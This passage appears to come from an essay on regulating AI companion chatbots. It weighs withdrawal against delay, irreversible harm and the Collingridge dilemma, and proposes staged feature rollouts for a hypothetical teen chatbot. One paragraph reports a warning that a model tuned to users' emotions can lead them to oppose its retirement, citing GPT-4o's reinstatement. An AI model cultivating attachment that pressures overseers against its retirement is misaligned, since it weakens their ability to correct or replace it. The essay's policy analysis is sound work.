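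This distress is usually a reason to withdraw a harmful product carefully, and only rarely a reason to keep it. If a bad Pip does its users 10 units of harm a year and withdrawal does them 5 units once, they are better off after six months. *Disrupted Companionship* cites an experiment in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), based on discussions in five Reddit communities, recommends a clear ending that directs users towards other people. It found that no major platform had deliberately designed one. A regulator could require a developer to plan such an ending before launch, when doing so takes little effort.

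### What delay cannot undo

Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending money on unnecessary controls but may allow irreversible warming. Some people with untreated depression die while they wait for help. A 7-year-old who struggles to read for another year may fall behind in every subject that depends on reading.

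Such losses can reverse the result of the two-period example. Suppose users who miss a good product in the first period also lose 4 units in the second because they can't fully catch up. Waiting for the study is then worth 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 units, which is less than the 4 units from deploying a product whose harm can't be stopped.

So a regulator has to ask whether releasing a product could do irreversible harm and whether delaying it could. A reading tutor is a good candidate for early release, because a teacher can correct most of its mistakes and a lost year of reading matters. A talking teddy bear is a poor candidate, because children lose little by waiting and might be affected for a long time. Pip is a harder case, since a depressed teenager could suffer permanent harm from either release or delay. One answer is to give early access to the few teenagers who would lose most by waiting,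 as expanded access does with unapproved drugs, while a trial goes ahead for the others.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which affects any new technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

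Emotional attachment makes the dilemma worse for chatbots. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that the opportunity for effective regulation closes once attachment becomes widespread. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Something like this happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back within days after users objected to losing it. OpenAI still retired it six months later, so late correction was slow but possible.

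Li and colleagues propose acting before the evidence is complete. They would scale the evidence required to what a developer claims for its product and how the product could plausibly cause harm, so a single-task tool would need much less long-term evidence than a chatbot that offers companionship or regular personal advice. Developers would state which groups they had studied and for how long, and could test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence accumulated. Li and colleagues don't ask for proof that a product causes no long-term harm, and they want stronger evidence before anyone imposes more restrictive measures.

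This is a sensible compromise, but it has two weaknesses. A company could reduce its burden of proof by claiming less, as it can under medical device rules. A safeguard can also hurt users even if the company can easily reverse it. Switching off Pip's memory takes a minute, but to a girl who has confided in Pip for a year, it might feel like losing a friend.

Developers could avoid much of the second problem by testing safeguards on new users, who have nothing to lose yet. Pip could launch without its riskiest features, such as long-term memory and expressions of affection, and the developer could turn them on for a small random group. If that group did as well as the others after a year, more users could have the features. If it did worse, the developer would have to withdraw them from a few hundred teenagers instead of several million.
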